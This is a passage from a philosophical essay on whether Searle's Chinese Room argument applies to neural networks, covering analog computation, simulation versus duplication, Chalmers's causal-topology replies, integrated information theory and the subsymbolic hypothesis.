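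Step-by-step simulation fails when a network's weights can be any real numbers, because a real number may have infinitely many digits with no rule for working them out. Suppose all computer programs are listed in order, and a weight between 0 and 1 has one digit after the decimal point for each program. The digit is 1 if the program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no step-by-step procedure can work out all these digits. But a network with this weight could keep multiplying it by ten to bring each digit to the front, and so answer questions that no serial computer can.

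In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) use a similar trick. They pack the designs of an infinite family of logic circuits, one for each length of input, into a single weight. A fixed network of about 1,000 units then reads off the circuit for the length of its input. They show that networks of this kind can answer every yes-or-no question about strings of 0s and 1s, including questions that no computer can answer, if the number of steps can grow exponentially with the length of the string.

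If the number of steps can grow only polynomially, that is, as a fixed power of the input's length, these networks can solve exactly the problems in a class called P/poly. An ordinary computer could solve these problems in polynomial time if given a short hint for each input length. The class goes beyond ordinary computation because the hint may contain information that no computer could have worked out.

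The man can't simulate such a network indefinitely, because nobody could write its weight in his rule book. A defender of computational theories of mind could therefore reject Searle's first premise. *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope of the Church Turing Thesis* takes this approach, arguing that some formal systems are more expressive than Turing machines and can't be reduced to them, and that this resolves the Chinese Room argument.

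But the extra power depends on having unlimited time. Siegelmann and Sontag compare their weights with the stiffness of a spring, which affects how the spring moves even though nobody can measure it perfectly. Over any finite period, they say, a rational number could replace the true value and the spring would behave in much the same way. Every conversation in Chinese also ends after finitely many steps, so the man could use rational weights too. If each step magnifies a rounding error at most tenfold, he needs only one more digit of accuracy for each further step.

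The extra power also disappears if the network is noisy. Maass and Orponen show in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that even arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce analog networks to the power of finite automata. Roughly speaking, noise obscures the later digits of an activation, so the network has only a limited number of reliably distinguishable states. Siegelmann and Sontag's networks tolerate small enough changes, but longer computations depend on later digits, which any constant amount of noise eventually obscures.

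More realistic noise limits networks further. In *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions*, Maass and Sontag show that networks can't even do everything finite automata can if the noise follows a bell curve, or is of another common kind that can push a network into a large part of its possible states. This is less of a handicap than it may sound, since any real computer with a fixed amount of memory is also a finite automaton.

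Physical units always have some noise, so a real network is unlikely to answer questions that a serial machine can't. The man still couldn't reproduce the exact states of a noisy analog network. He could imitate the noise by throwing dice, and so give each answer with the same probability as the network. But his throws wouldn't match the actual fluctuations in its units, so he wouldn't reproduce the particular sequence of states that led to an answer. Harnad's three rooms require the states themselves to match, so someone who thinks the exact states of an analog network matter could reject his comparison.

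It is hard to see why properties that a serial machine can't simulate would matter to understanding Chinese. Our neurons are noisy and never fire in exactly the same way twice, yet we understand sentences. Chinese speakers also don't need to be able to tell which computer programs eventually stop. A network that could do this would escape Searle's argument from serial machines, but the ability would be no reason to think it understood Chinese.

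## Simulated networks and physical networks

A Chinese speaker's brain is itself a network, and it understands Chinese. People at Berkeley and MIT used this fact to answer Searle before he published his argument, in what is called the brain simulator reply. They described a program that simulates the actual sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads stories and answers questions about them, rather than using scripts about restaurants. Anyone who denies that a machine running this program understands the stories would seemingly also have to deny that the speaker does, since the two don't differ at the level of the synapses.

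Searle found the brain simulator reply odd coming from a believer in strong AI. He understood strong AI to hold that the mind is like a program, so nobody needs to study the brain to find out how the mind works. This objection applies less to connectionists, who borrowed from the brain from the start.

### The man and the water pipes

In his main answer, Searle replaces the paper symbols with an elaborate set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese characters arrive, the man looks up in an English program which valves to open and close. After he has turned all the right ones, the Chinese answers come out at the far end of the pipes. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If anyone thinks that the man and the pipes understand it together, Searle again imagines the man doing everything in his head.

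The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this example rests on different evidence from the original room. The man now only helps move the water, so his failure to understand Chinese is weak evidence. The example persuades us instead through our feeling that plumbing couldn't understand anything, much as Leibniz's visitor felt about the mill. Kurzweil objects that the same reasoning would apply to brains, since they work by changing the concentrations of neurotransmitters, which are just as meaningless as water.

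It is also unclear how much the pipes contribute to the computation. If the man gets every firing from the program, the pipes only display his results, and he could record them on paper instead. But if the water pressure at each junction opened the next valves, nobody would need to consult a program, and the pipes would be a physical network in an unusual material. Searle thinks that neither version would understand Chinese. A connectionist might still distinguish them, because only the second has connections that function like synapses.

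Searle objects that the simulation reproduces the formal structure of the neuron firings but not the brain's "causal properties, its ability to produce intentional states".

### Simulation and duplication

In Searle's sense, simulating something means reproducing its form, while duplicating it means reproducing its causal powers. Simulated storms and stomachs have only the form, and Searle says no one would expect to get milk from a program that simulates lactation. He suspects that people make an exception for the mind because they are still dualists at heart and think of it as something abstract, with no essential connection to the body.

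But some simulations do produce the real thing. A contributor to the forum discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that people can play Atari games on a simulated Atari console. The neuroscientist Anil Seth writes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that a simulation is guaranteed to produce the thing it simulates only if computation is enough for that thing. Computation is enough for a console game, but not for rain, which has to contain water. So we can't tell from the storm example whether computation is enough for understanding.

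In *Scientific American*, Searle added a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds. From it he derived his requirement that anything else with a mind must match the brain's causal powers. In the same way, an electric engine that drives a car as fast as a petrol engine must be at least as powerful, though it can work quite differently. As evidence that the details of the brain matter, he notes that certain kinds of thirst come from neurons in the hypothalamus, which fire because of the peptide angiotensin II.

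The requirement that an artificial mind share the brain's causal powers means little until we know which powers count. Churchland and Churchland point out that a brain also has the power to smell bad when it rots. Demanding that an artificial mind share all the brain's powers would be like demanding that a flying machine lay eggs. Searle agrees that only the relevant powers matter, and says that aeroplanes don't need feathers but do have to overcome gravity. We can tell that feathers are optional because we know what lift is, but nobody has a comparable account of understanding that we could use to decide whether neurochemistry is optional too.

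### Searle's three-way choice

When Searle asked in 1993 what makes two networks the same, he offered connectionists who believe in strong AI three answers, and objected to each:

- If what matters is the computation, a man can carry it out by hand, as in Harnad's three rooms, and the Chinese Room argument applies.
- If what matters is the network's form in any medium whatever, a hall full of people can have that form. Searle thinks it "out of the question for empirical reasons" that they would thereby have the causal powers of neurons.
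- If what matters is physical features such as voltage levels and impedance, the claim is no longer about computation. It is speculative neurobiology.

The only objection to the physical answer is that it abandons strong AI. Searle had already considered whether a computer might give off consciousness as it gives off heat and a humming noise. He called the idea scientifically out of the question but conceded that it is logically possible. Any such consciousness would come from the hardware, which is irrelevant according to strong AI. He had responded similarly to the "many mansions" reply of 1980, which says that engineers will eventually build devices with whatever causal processes a mind needs, and that those devices will be artificial intelligence. His only real objection was that this replaces a precise thesis with a promise to call anything that works artificial intelligence. A connectionist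 who chooses the physical answer can therefore still hope to build a machine that understands Chinese.

Searle's objection to the second answer is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on what a crowd could and couldn't do, and he supports it only with the Chinese gym and the example of cocaine. The philosopher Andy Clark, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, accepts something like the second answer. He agrees with Searle that Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants, but thinks the mistake was to look for a mind's organisation in large, sentence-like pieces. He thinks the fine-grained organisation that neural networks have is what matters.

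The three answers also omit a possibility, because Searle's physical option doesn't distinguish how a network is physically arranged from what it is made of. A mind might need a separate physical part for every unit, with real connections between the parts, even if the parts could be neurons, transistors or pipes. A simulation could fail to meet this condition, so the condition concerns more than computation. But it doesn't depend on any particular voltage or chemical, so calling it neurobiology would be misleading.

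### What it takes to run a program

The main reply to Searle comes from Chalmers's *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993), which makes precise the idea that a running program is a causal process. On his definition, a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Each formal state must correspond to a group of physical states, and each physical state must reliably cause one that corresponds to the next formal state. This must hold for every transition in the computation, including those that never occur. When a computation's state has many components, as a network's does, each component must correspond to an independent part of the system, most naturally a separate region.

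The small network that detects when exactly one input is on shows how demanding this is. Units A and B and the output unit can each be on or off, which gives 8 internal states, and there are 4 possible inputs. A circuit that implements the network must therefore get 8 × 4 = 32 transitions right. If A is on and B is off, for example, the output unit must be on at the next step. If each next state were picked at random from the 8, the chance of getting all 32 right would be

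$$\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^{32} \approx \frac{1}{8 \times 10^{28}}$$

Chalmers similarly calculates that a computation with 1,000 components, each of which can take ten values, has at least $10^{1000}$ transitions. So although some pattern in Searle's wall may match a single run of WordStar, there is no reason to think the wall would have responded correctly to different keystrokes.

Chalmers thinks this exposes an equivocation in Searle's axioms. A program is syntactic, but a machine running it is a physical system, in which circuits and voltages affect one another much as neurons do. Axiom 1 is true of the program, but strong AI is a claim about the machine. He says it is still an open question how either the machine or the brain comes to have meaning.

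Searle could reply that a computer simulating a storm also contains real causes, but it doesn't make anything wet. Chalmers answers by distinguishing properties that depend only on a system's *causal topology*, the pattern in which its parts affect one another regardless of what they are made of, from properties that depend on more. Most properties, including digestion, are of the second kind. If someone gradually replaced a stomach's parts with metal ones that affected one another in the same pattern, at some point it would stop breaking down food, so even an exact simulation of digestion digests nothing. But if mental properties depend only on causal topology, an exact enough simulation of a mind has a mind.

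Chalmers gives separate arguments for two kinds of mental property. He thinks a state such as belief or learning is defined by its causal role, meaning its causes and effects. Two systems with the same causal topology would then share such states almost by definition, apart from whatever depends on their surroundings. Searle would reject the definition because he thinks a belief has intrinsic meaning beyond its role. Conscious experience is a harder case because Chalmers himself denies that a causal role defines what it is like to see red, so he relies on a thought experiment about replacing neurons.

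### From neurons to a single demon

In a 1980 response to Searle, Zenon Pylyshyn described replacing your brain cells one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs as the cells. He wrote that you would probably go on speaking exactly as before, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it", though it is hard to say at which chip that would happen.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this idea to the Chinese Room with the story of Otto, whose neurons are failing. Surgeons fit an artificial neuron beside the first one to fail, and Searle unknowingly operates it by radio from his room. When the neighbouring neurons stimulate it, a light comes on. Searle consults his program and works some switches, and the device releases neurotransmitter as the old neuron would have. As the disease progresses, Searle takes over more and more of Otto's brain, but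 Otto's behaviour never changes. The question is whether Otto understood less after the first replacement, or after the millionth.

Chalmers, who also uses the case in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), extends it to Searle's room. He replaces each neuron with a little demon that plays the same causal role. The demons then take over their neighbours' jobs one by one until a single demon does everything, moving between marks on paper or working in its head. This demon is in the position of Searle's man. Since every step preserves the causal topology, Chalmers concludes that the experiences remain and belong to the whole system. He sees no more reason for the demon to share them than for it to share the experiences of an ant that crawls into its skull.

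To show that the experiences couldn't have changed along the series, Chalmers supposes that they did. Two systems in the series must then differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences. He takes the one with more neurons and imagines installing a silicon circuit next to the neurons it would replace, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch changes the person's experience, say from red to blue. But the causal topology stays the same, so the person can't remark on the change, and any thought that something strange had happened would have no effect on anything else. Chalmers finds it absurd that people's experiences could switch back and forth between red and blue without their ever noticing.

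Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, objects that the conclusion of this argument is already contained in its premises. Chalmers stipulates that the two circuits have the same effects, which guarantees that nobody would report a difference. Flipping the switch might turn feeling off altogether, and the person would still say "I am feeling". Harnad compares feeling with heat and movement. A simulated furnace doesn't heat a house, and anyone can check that. If feeling also depends on physical dynamics rather than on computation, a simulation would lack feeling just as the simulated furnace lacks heat, but nobody could observe this from outside. He doesn't claim that the dynamics must be those of neurons.

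Harnad is right that the replacement argument doesn't prove that experience depends only on causal topology. Seth reports Ned Block's objection that it begs the question, and adds that a change in experience need not involve an experience of change. But if feeling could vanish while everything a person says about it stays the same, then what people say about their own minds is poor evidence of what is in them. This is awkward for defenders of the Chinese Room, because Searle's argument depends on believing the man when he says he doesn't understand Chinese. Harnad can reply that he asks us to imagine being the man, not to rely on what the man says.

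The objection is also weaker against claims about understanding than against claims about experience. Harnad applies it to both because he thinks that only felt thoughts have intrinsic meaning. But someone who thinks that understanding Chinese means having states with the right causal roles can accept everything he says about feeling and still hold that the silicon speaker understands Chinese.

Other critics doubt that the replacement could even begin. Seth draws on Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, who argue that what neurons do depends too much on their physical makeup for silicon to reproduce it. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals in the brain by diffusing straight through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. A 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels suggests that neurons fire some of their spikes to protect themselves from a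 build-up of damaging chemicals, and a chip would not need this protection. If the chips behaved differently from the cells, Otto's behaviour would change too, and we could conclude nothing about his mind. These facts make an exact replacement very unlikely in practice, but they don't show that the mind needs whatever would be lost.

If Chalmers is right, a simulated network understands Chinese if the same network, physically built, would. But it doesn't follow that any of the networks engineers train understands Chinese, because the argument concerns copies of brains, and those networks are not copies of anyone's brain.

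### What present hardware does

Most networks today run on graphics processors, where they exist largely as numbers in memory. Thousands of arithmetic circuits compute the activations in a layer by fetching weights and activations, multiplying them, adding up the products and writing the results back. Many of these operations happen at once, so the processing is not strictly serial, but no circuit is dedicated to a particular unit. If 10,000 circuits shared the work of a model with 70 billion weights, each would perform about seven million multiplications for every fragment of text, nearly all of them for different connections.

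A graphics processor therefore resembles Chalmers's thought experiment shortly before the end, with thousands of demons left instead of one. Chalmers would say that the causal topology remains, because changing the number stored for one unit reliably leads to the right changes in the numbers for others. A critic could answer that those numbers affect one another only because the control circuits keep bringing them together, and that a different program would make the same memory cells interact differently. Both descriptions of the chip are accurate, but Chalmers and the critic disagree about whether causes that pass through shared machinery count as connections between units.

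Neuromorphic chips, which engineers model on nervous systems, come closer to being physical networks. Some communicate by spikes, as neurons do. Others are analogue, and use the physical behaviour of their components instead of arithmetic. For example, a weight can be how easily current flows through a component, and currents that meet in a wire add up without a separate adding circuit. However, some digital designs use one circuit for many units in turn, rather than giving each unit its own.

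Churchland and Churchland used an early example of this approach against Searle in 1990. Carver Mead and his colleagues at the California Institute of Technology had built an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea as analogue chips, with circuits based on the cat's retina and the barn owl's cochlea. The chips responded in real time to real light and real sound, and their output closely resembled that of the organs. Churchland and Churchland stressed that the chips were not the mere simulations that Searle derided. The chips contained no neurochemicals, so neurochemicals can't be necessary for what a retina does.

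In Searle's terms, Mead had duplicated some of the retina's causal powers. This is good evidence against the suspicion that every biochemical detail matters, at least for the early stages of vision and hearing. Churchland and Churchland acknowledged that it is not evidence that the chips saw or heard anything, since the artificial retina had no thalamus or cortex to send its output to.

Some computations can't easily be separated from the hardware that performs them. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure programmable chips. Seth describes how some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components lay in relation to the power supply. Others worked only near a certain room temperature, so Thompson tried evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures. Hinton calls such computation "mortal", because it can't outlive the hardware it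 runs on. Ordinary software is "immortal", since it gives the same results on any suitable machine, but keeping every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0 takes constant error correction, which uses energy. Because brains use so little energy, Seth infers that they probably don't perform immortal computations. If he is right, Searle's man could follow a description of what a brain computes without performing the same computation.

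### Integrated information theory

The difference between simulated and physical networks is decisive in integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi). Φ is roughly the extent to which a whole system constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. Two physical units that copy each other have a Φ above zero, because each constrains the other and cutting either connection would end this mutual constraint. A network in which signals travel only forwards has a Φ of zero, even if every unit has its own circuit.

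In *Consciousness* (2014), the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch conclude from the theory that a detailed computer simulation of a human brain would not be conscious, just as a simulated giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer. They suspect that the computer itself, though as real as a brain, would divide into many tiny systems with low Φ, because each element of a digital circuit connects to so few others. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) puts Φ for an exact simulation of a brain at about zero. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) notes that the result would be the same whatever program the computer was running.

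The theory nevertheless allows for artificial consciousness. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its physical causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. Consciousness would then depend on that structure rather than on the material or the computation, a possibility that Searle's three-way choice left out. The theory also contradicts Chalmers, because *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that the logic of software can be highly integrated even when the hardware executing it is not.

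Chalmers has questioned whether the theory has this consequence, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) sets out his puzzle. Under the theory, we consider every way of dividing a system into parts, at every level of abstraction, and keep the one with the highest Φ. It is then unclear why a computer simulating a brain should not score highly when we take the simulated neurons as its parts. One answer is that two systems can go through the same states and still differ in Φ, because Φ also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, and even inactive elements contribute to it.

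*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) makes a similar objection. The theory is supposed to describe a system from its own point of view, but its defenders begin by classifying the system as a digital computer and treating the hardware elements as its units, a choice made from outside the system. A unit might instead be some combination of elements that captures the system's organisation better.

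This is a serious objection, because the verdict on simulated brains depends on the choice of units. Measurement can't settle the matter, since Φ is far too hard to calculate for a whole processor. Tononi and Koch extrapolated their conclusion from small circuits. It gives someone who already accepts the theory a reason to distinguish physical networks from simulated ones, which Harnad said the connectionist lacked, but it gives anyone else little reason to do so.

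### Biological naturalism

Seth doubts that even a physical network would be conscious unless it was in some sense alive. He takes the name "biological naturalism" from Searle, who used it for the view that conscious states are higher-level features of the brain's biology. Seth uses it for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

Part of his case is that a brain has no clear boundary between software and hardware. The rest concerns what he thinks experience is for. On the theory he favours, what we perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals, which it keeps correcting to reduce its errors. Some of those signals come from inside the body, and the guesses about them help keep the body in a state it can survive in. He suggests that emotions are experiences of this kind. Even single cells work to stay alive, by continually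 rebuilding the material they consist of, whereas a computer, like a car factory, produces something other than itself.

If this is right, simulating a brain on a digital computer would not make the computer conscious, however accurate the simulation. Neuromorphic hardware might have a better chance of being conscious if consciousness depends on properties such as continuous change or precise timing, which a physical network can share with a brain. But on the stronger versions of Seth's view, the network would also have to be alive. He doesn't insist that a conscious system be carbon-based, and he claims only to have made the idea that computation is enough for consciousness less plausible, not to have refuted it.

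In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Johannes Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. This matters for networks because a chip could have continuous dynamics or fine timing without being alive. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* accepts that if some biological feature is part of consciousness, a simulation without it won't be conscious. But it concludes that a conscious machine must reproduce the feature, not that no machine could. *Life as Plasmas* is closer to Seth. It says a conscious system must physically maintain itself against the tendency to run down, a condition that integrated information theory doesn't impose.

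Seth's argument is about consciousness. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, so an accurate enough simulation of intelligent behaviour may be intelligent. Whether his argument applies to understanding Chinese depends on how understanding is related to consciousness. Searle came to link the two closely, and if he is right, a machine that isn't conscious can't understand anything. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who rejects the link can hold that running a program produces understanding without producing consciousness.

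Consciousness wouldn't be enough for understanding in any case. The man in the room is alive and conscious, and his brain presumably has as much integrated information as anyone else's, but he still doesn't know what the characters mean.

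## Whether syntax in the units rules out meaning in the patterns

Churchland and Churchland give a shorter argument that networks escape the Chinese Room argument, and it doesn't depend on the hardware. They say Searle's argument is about machines that manipulate symbols by *structure-sensitive* rules, which apply according to how the symbols are arranged. One such rule lets a machine that has written "P and Q" then write P, whatever P and Q are.

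A network's basic operation is to turn one *vector*, or list of numbers, into another. For example, the small network that detects exactly one active input turns the input (1, 0) into (1, 0) at its hidden units, and then into a single 1 at its output. A network may learn to manipulate symbols, much as a person learns algebra, but it doesn't have to. Churchland and Churchland conclude that "vector transformers" would be safe from Searle's argument even if the argument were sound.

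Searle answered that his argument "applies to any computational system". Chalmers defends connectionism against Searle, but on this point he agrees with him.

### Two meanings of "symbol"

Chalmers thinks the quick way out depends on an ambiguity in the word "symbol". Sometimes the word means any item that a computation operates on, whether or not it stands for anything. The 0s and 1s on a Turing machine's tape are symbols in this sense, which Chalmers calls *computational tokens*. More often, the word means an item that stands for something, as a Chinese character does. Chalmers calls these items *representations*.

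Searle's argument requires only that a system have computational tokens. A Turing machine's rules are formal whatever its 0s and 1s stand for, and so is the rule by which a threshold unit fires. Chalmers adds that almost all connectionist models run as computer programs, so an argument about programs applies to them directly.

Churchland and Churchland could correctly reply that they meant something narrower by "symbol manipulation". But Searle's first axiom covers everything formal, and structure-sensitive rules are only one example.

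Copeland also denies that networks normally do symbolic computation. He accepts that a network built to imitate an ordinary computer would do it. But in most networks, units excite and inhibit one another, and Copeland thinks this transforms numbers rather than numerals, which are written signs for numbers, such as "0.7". He has no strict definition of symbolic computation and doubts that there is one, so he compares new cases with clear ones, such as checking whether two stored strings are identical or moving a string one place to the left. He traces the trouble in Searle's arguments about networks to a failure to distinguish symbolic computation from what most networks do.

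Copeland's distinction fits a network of physical units, where an activation can be a voltage that nobody has to write down. It helps less with a network running on a digital chip, because the chip stores numerals and follows rules for combining them. Even for the physical network, Searle could say that a function from numbers to numbers is as abstract as a function from strings to strings. If a network understands Chinese only because it computes a numerical function, the fact that the function is numerical doesn't explain where the meaning comes from.

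### The subsymbolic hypothesis

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) gives another defence of networks, which concerns what their units stand for. It starts with the difference between following rules and using intuition. A beginner in physics solves problems by consciously applying rules stated in words. An expert often sees the answer without doing so, and most of us speak our own language in the same way. Smolensky calls whatever does this skilled work the "intuitive processor". Traditional AI assumed that it also follows rules, only unconsciously, and that its symbols mean much the same as words.

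Smolensky's alternative is the *subsymbolic hypothesis*, which has three parts:

- The state of the intuitive processor at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit. The weights determine how these numbers change.
- What corresponds to an ordinary concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns.
- In general, only a description of the units can be complete, formal and precise. A description in terms of concepts will leave something out, or will be informal or only roughly true.

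He illustrates this with a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained to turn English verbs into the past tense. We would describe its task as turning "go" into "went", but the network has no unit for "go". It has units for features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", and "go" is a pattern across many of these units.

Smolensky also considers giving each unit the meaning of a word and weighting the connections by how closely the concepts are associated. He rejects this because a network that only spread activity between associated concepts could never answer a question or judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Traditional programs get their power by performing complicated operations on symbols with simple meanings. A unit can only add up its inputs and respond, so in a network the complexity has to be in what the patterns represent.

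Smolensky also counts a network simulated by an ordinary program as subsymbolic, because the program's symbols stand for activations and weights rather than for things like elephants or restaurants. His distinction therefore covers more cases than Copeland's.

Smolensky's hypothesis is about how human skill works. In 1988 he thought a serious test of the connectionist approach was at least ten years away. Chalmers used the hypothesis against the Chinese Room, but Smolensky wasn't trying to answer Searle.

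### Exchanging labels and exchanging patterns

Chalmers calls a system symbolic if the items it computes on are also the items that represent, and subsymbolic if the items it computes on are finer-grained than the items that represent anything. He doesn't assume at the start that either kind has intrinsic meaning. For the moment, a "representation" is just something that *we* interpret as standing for something.

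Chalmers then applies Searle's argument to each kind of system. A traditional program might store the fact that Clyde is an elephant as (IS-A CLYDE ELEPHANT). The program treats ELEPHANT as a single item with no relevant parts, and it would have worked just as well if the programmer had called the item APPLE. Nothing about the item itself connects it with elephants rather than apples. Chalmers thinks this is what makes Searle's argument persuasive, because moving a featureless item around according to rules doesn't seem to give it a meaning.

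The Chinese Room argument could apply to a network's units or to its patterns of activity. Single units and connections are as featureless as the symbol ELEPHANT, but nobody claimed that they had meanings. The patterns, which are supposed to have meanings, do have internal structure. Chalmers says that if someone swapped the patterns for "elephant" and "dog", the network would stop working properly. Changing the weights to compensate would interfere with all its other representations.

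For example, three units can together represent three animals and three fruits, with an output unit that fires for animals. The output unit's three weights are each 1 and its threshold is 1.5, so it fires when at least two of the three units are on.

| Thing | Pattern | Total input | Output unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | fires |
| Dog | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | fires |
| Horse | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | fires |
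| Apple | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | stays off |
| Pear | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | stays off |
| Plum | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | stays off |

No unit stands for "animal", because each is active for two animals and one fruit. If we swap the patterns for "elephant" and "apple", the output unit fires for "apple" and not for "elephant".

No new weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ and new threshold $\theta$ can repair the network. The elephant is now (1, 0, 0), so we need $w_1 > \theta$. The apple is now (1, 1, 0), so we need $w_1 + w_2 \leq \theta$, which requires $w_2$ to be negative. The dog is still (0, 1, 1), so we need $w_2 + w_3 > \theta$. Since $w_2$ is negative, $w_3$ alone must be greater than $\theta$. But then the output unit also fires for the plum, which it should not.

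This is a fair comparison with the traditional program, because exchanging labels also requires repairs. If we changed ELEPHANT to APPLE in only one stored fact, the program would draw the wrong conclusions about Clyde. We have to exchange the labels everywhere, including in the table that turns them into printed words. Such a repair is always possible for labels, but for patterns it may require adding units.

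The computer stores ELEPHANT as a string of bits, perhaps eight of them, so someone might object that this symbol has parts too. Chalmers replies that the program always handles these bits together, and that any other string of eight would work as well. The bits affect what the symbol does no more than the letters of "chair" affect what the word does in a sentence. In a distributed pattern, however, each unit has its own effects on the rest of the network. In the example, turning on the second unit is enough to change the pattern for an apple into the pattern for an elephant.

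### Meaning at a different level

Chalmers uses this difference to revise Axiom 3, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. In his version, syntax at one level is never sufficient for meaning *at the same level*. He thinks language makes the original axiom plausible. Grammar applies to words, and words also have meanings, so someone can know how to arrange "cat" and "mat" in a sentence without knowing what they mean. Likewise, the man in the room handles whole characters, which are also what Chinese readers interpret.

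The revised axiom still counts against a traditional program, which operates on the same items that are supposed to have meanings, but not against a distributed network, where the rules apply to units and any meaning belongs to patterns. Chalmers compares how meaning might arise with how the laws of heat arise from the motion of particles.

He doesn't claim to have shown that networks have intrinsic meaning. He admits that it is a mystery how meaning could come from syntax, even at a much higher level, but says we already face the same mystery with brains.

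Searle has a reason to reject the revision. When the man calculates a distributed network's activations by hand, he handles only numerals that stand for them, and he still learns no Chinese. If the room supports Axiom 3 when he moves characters around, it seems to support it equally when he adds numbers, and nothing in his experience suggests that the level matters.

Chalmers says he is answering Searle's axioms, not the original thought experiment, and he concedes that the shorter, axiomatic version may lose some of the original's force. He has to add the systems reply to deal with the man who calculates a network, and much of his argument then depends on that reply.

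### Physical laws and formal rules

Searle could also say that patterns can't have meanings because they result entirely from syntax. Chalmers expects this reply and answers that the same is true of the human brain. A neuron fires or stays silent because of the signals that reach it, regardless of what those signals mean. At a lower level, everything in the brain obeys the laws of physics. If a system could never have meaning when all its parts follow rules that ignore meaning, our brains couldn't have meaning either.

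Obeying a physical law is different from having a formal definition. A planet obeys the law of gravity because it has mass. A program that predicts the planet's orbit also follows rules, but its rules are for symbols, which can be made of anything. In Searle's example, someone could build the computer from old beer cans and power it with windmills.

Searle accepts that the brain runs programs in a trivial sense, but he credits its causal powers with producing the mind. The brain is therefore a counterexample only to the broad claim that nothing with content-blind parts can have meaning, which is roughly what Chalmers attributes to Searle when he translates "syntactic" as "following rules". It doesn't refute Searle's narrower claim that a formal pattern is not sufficient for meaning by itself.

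The example of the brain still helps the connectionist, because it shows that patterns of activity can have meaning even when the individual units understand nothing. If the patterns in a network are meaningless, there must be a further reason, and for Searle it has to be that the network lacks the right causal powers.

### The luminous room

Causal powers are also at the centre of a dispute about an analogy with light, which Churchland and Churchland use to attack Axiom 3. They imagine an opponent of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The opponent argues as follows:

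1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor suffice for it.

The opponent supports the third premise with the experiment Pinker borrowed, in which someone waves a magnet in a dark room and sees no light. We now know that the magnet moves too slowly to produce visible light, by a factor of about $10^{15}$. Waving it up and down once a second produces electromagnetic waves about 300,000 kilometres long, while visible light has wavelengths of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Maxwell could have said that the room was full of light too feeble for anyone to see, but in the 1860s people would have laughed at him. His best reply would have been that the third premise begged the question, that the dark room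 was not evidence either way, and that physicists would have to find out whether electromagnetic waves behave like light.

Churchland and Churchland think defenders of symbolic AI should reply to Searle that his room seems to contain no understanding, but we know too little about meaning to trust that impression. They point out that intelligent people have been wrong in this way before. George Berkeley couldn't make sense of the idea that sound is only waves in the air, and Goethe found it inconceivable that light could consist of small particles.

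Searle objects that the two cases are not alike. Physics explains light by what electromagnetic radiation causes, whereas formal symbols, considered only as symbols, cause nothing beyond the program's next step. He argues that scientists will not discover hidden powers in 0s and 1s, because their only relevant properties are abstract ones we already know. If the Churchlands instead mean the physical powers of the machine, Searle accepts the analogy but says it no longer supports strong AI. He also denies that Axiom 3 begs the question, because he takes it to be a logical truth.

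Searle is right that nobody will discover anything new about the number 0. But in the story about Maxwell, people were ignorant about light as well as magnets. We may know everything relevant about 0s and 1s and still not know what understanding is, and research on understanding might show that it requires only a certain organisation of causes. The analogy fails only if this is logically impossible, as Searle thinks.

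His point about causes also affects Chalmers's defence of networks. Chalmers relies on the fact that each unit in a pattern has its own effects, but an activation of 0.8, considered only as a number, has no more causal power than a 0 or a 1. The voltages or memory cells that carry the number produce the effects. The argument about levels therefore depends on Chalmers's other claim, that a running program is a causal process.

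### One unit for each concept

Chalmers's defence doesn't cover *localist* networks, which have a separate unit for each concept. In these networks, the items computed on are also the items that represent, so Chalmers counts the networks as symbolic, whatever their wiring. The small network that detects exactly one active input is an example, because each of its hidden units has a simple meaning. Whether a system is protected from the argument therefore depends on how it represents things, not on whether it consists of units and connections.

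Suppose neuroscientists found a woman with one neuron that fired whenever she thought of elephants, and no other neurons that did the same job. Nobody would conclude that she didn't know what elephants were. The neuron has a complicated interior, but if the rest of her brain responds only to whether it fires, that interior contributes no more to its meaning than the eight bits contribute to the meaning of ELEPHANT. So either the revised axiom is too strict, or a single item can get its meaning from how it is connected to everything else.

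### Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism

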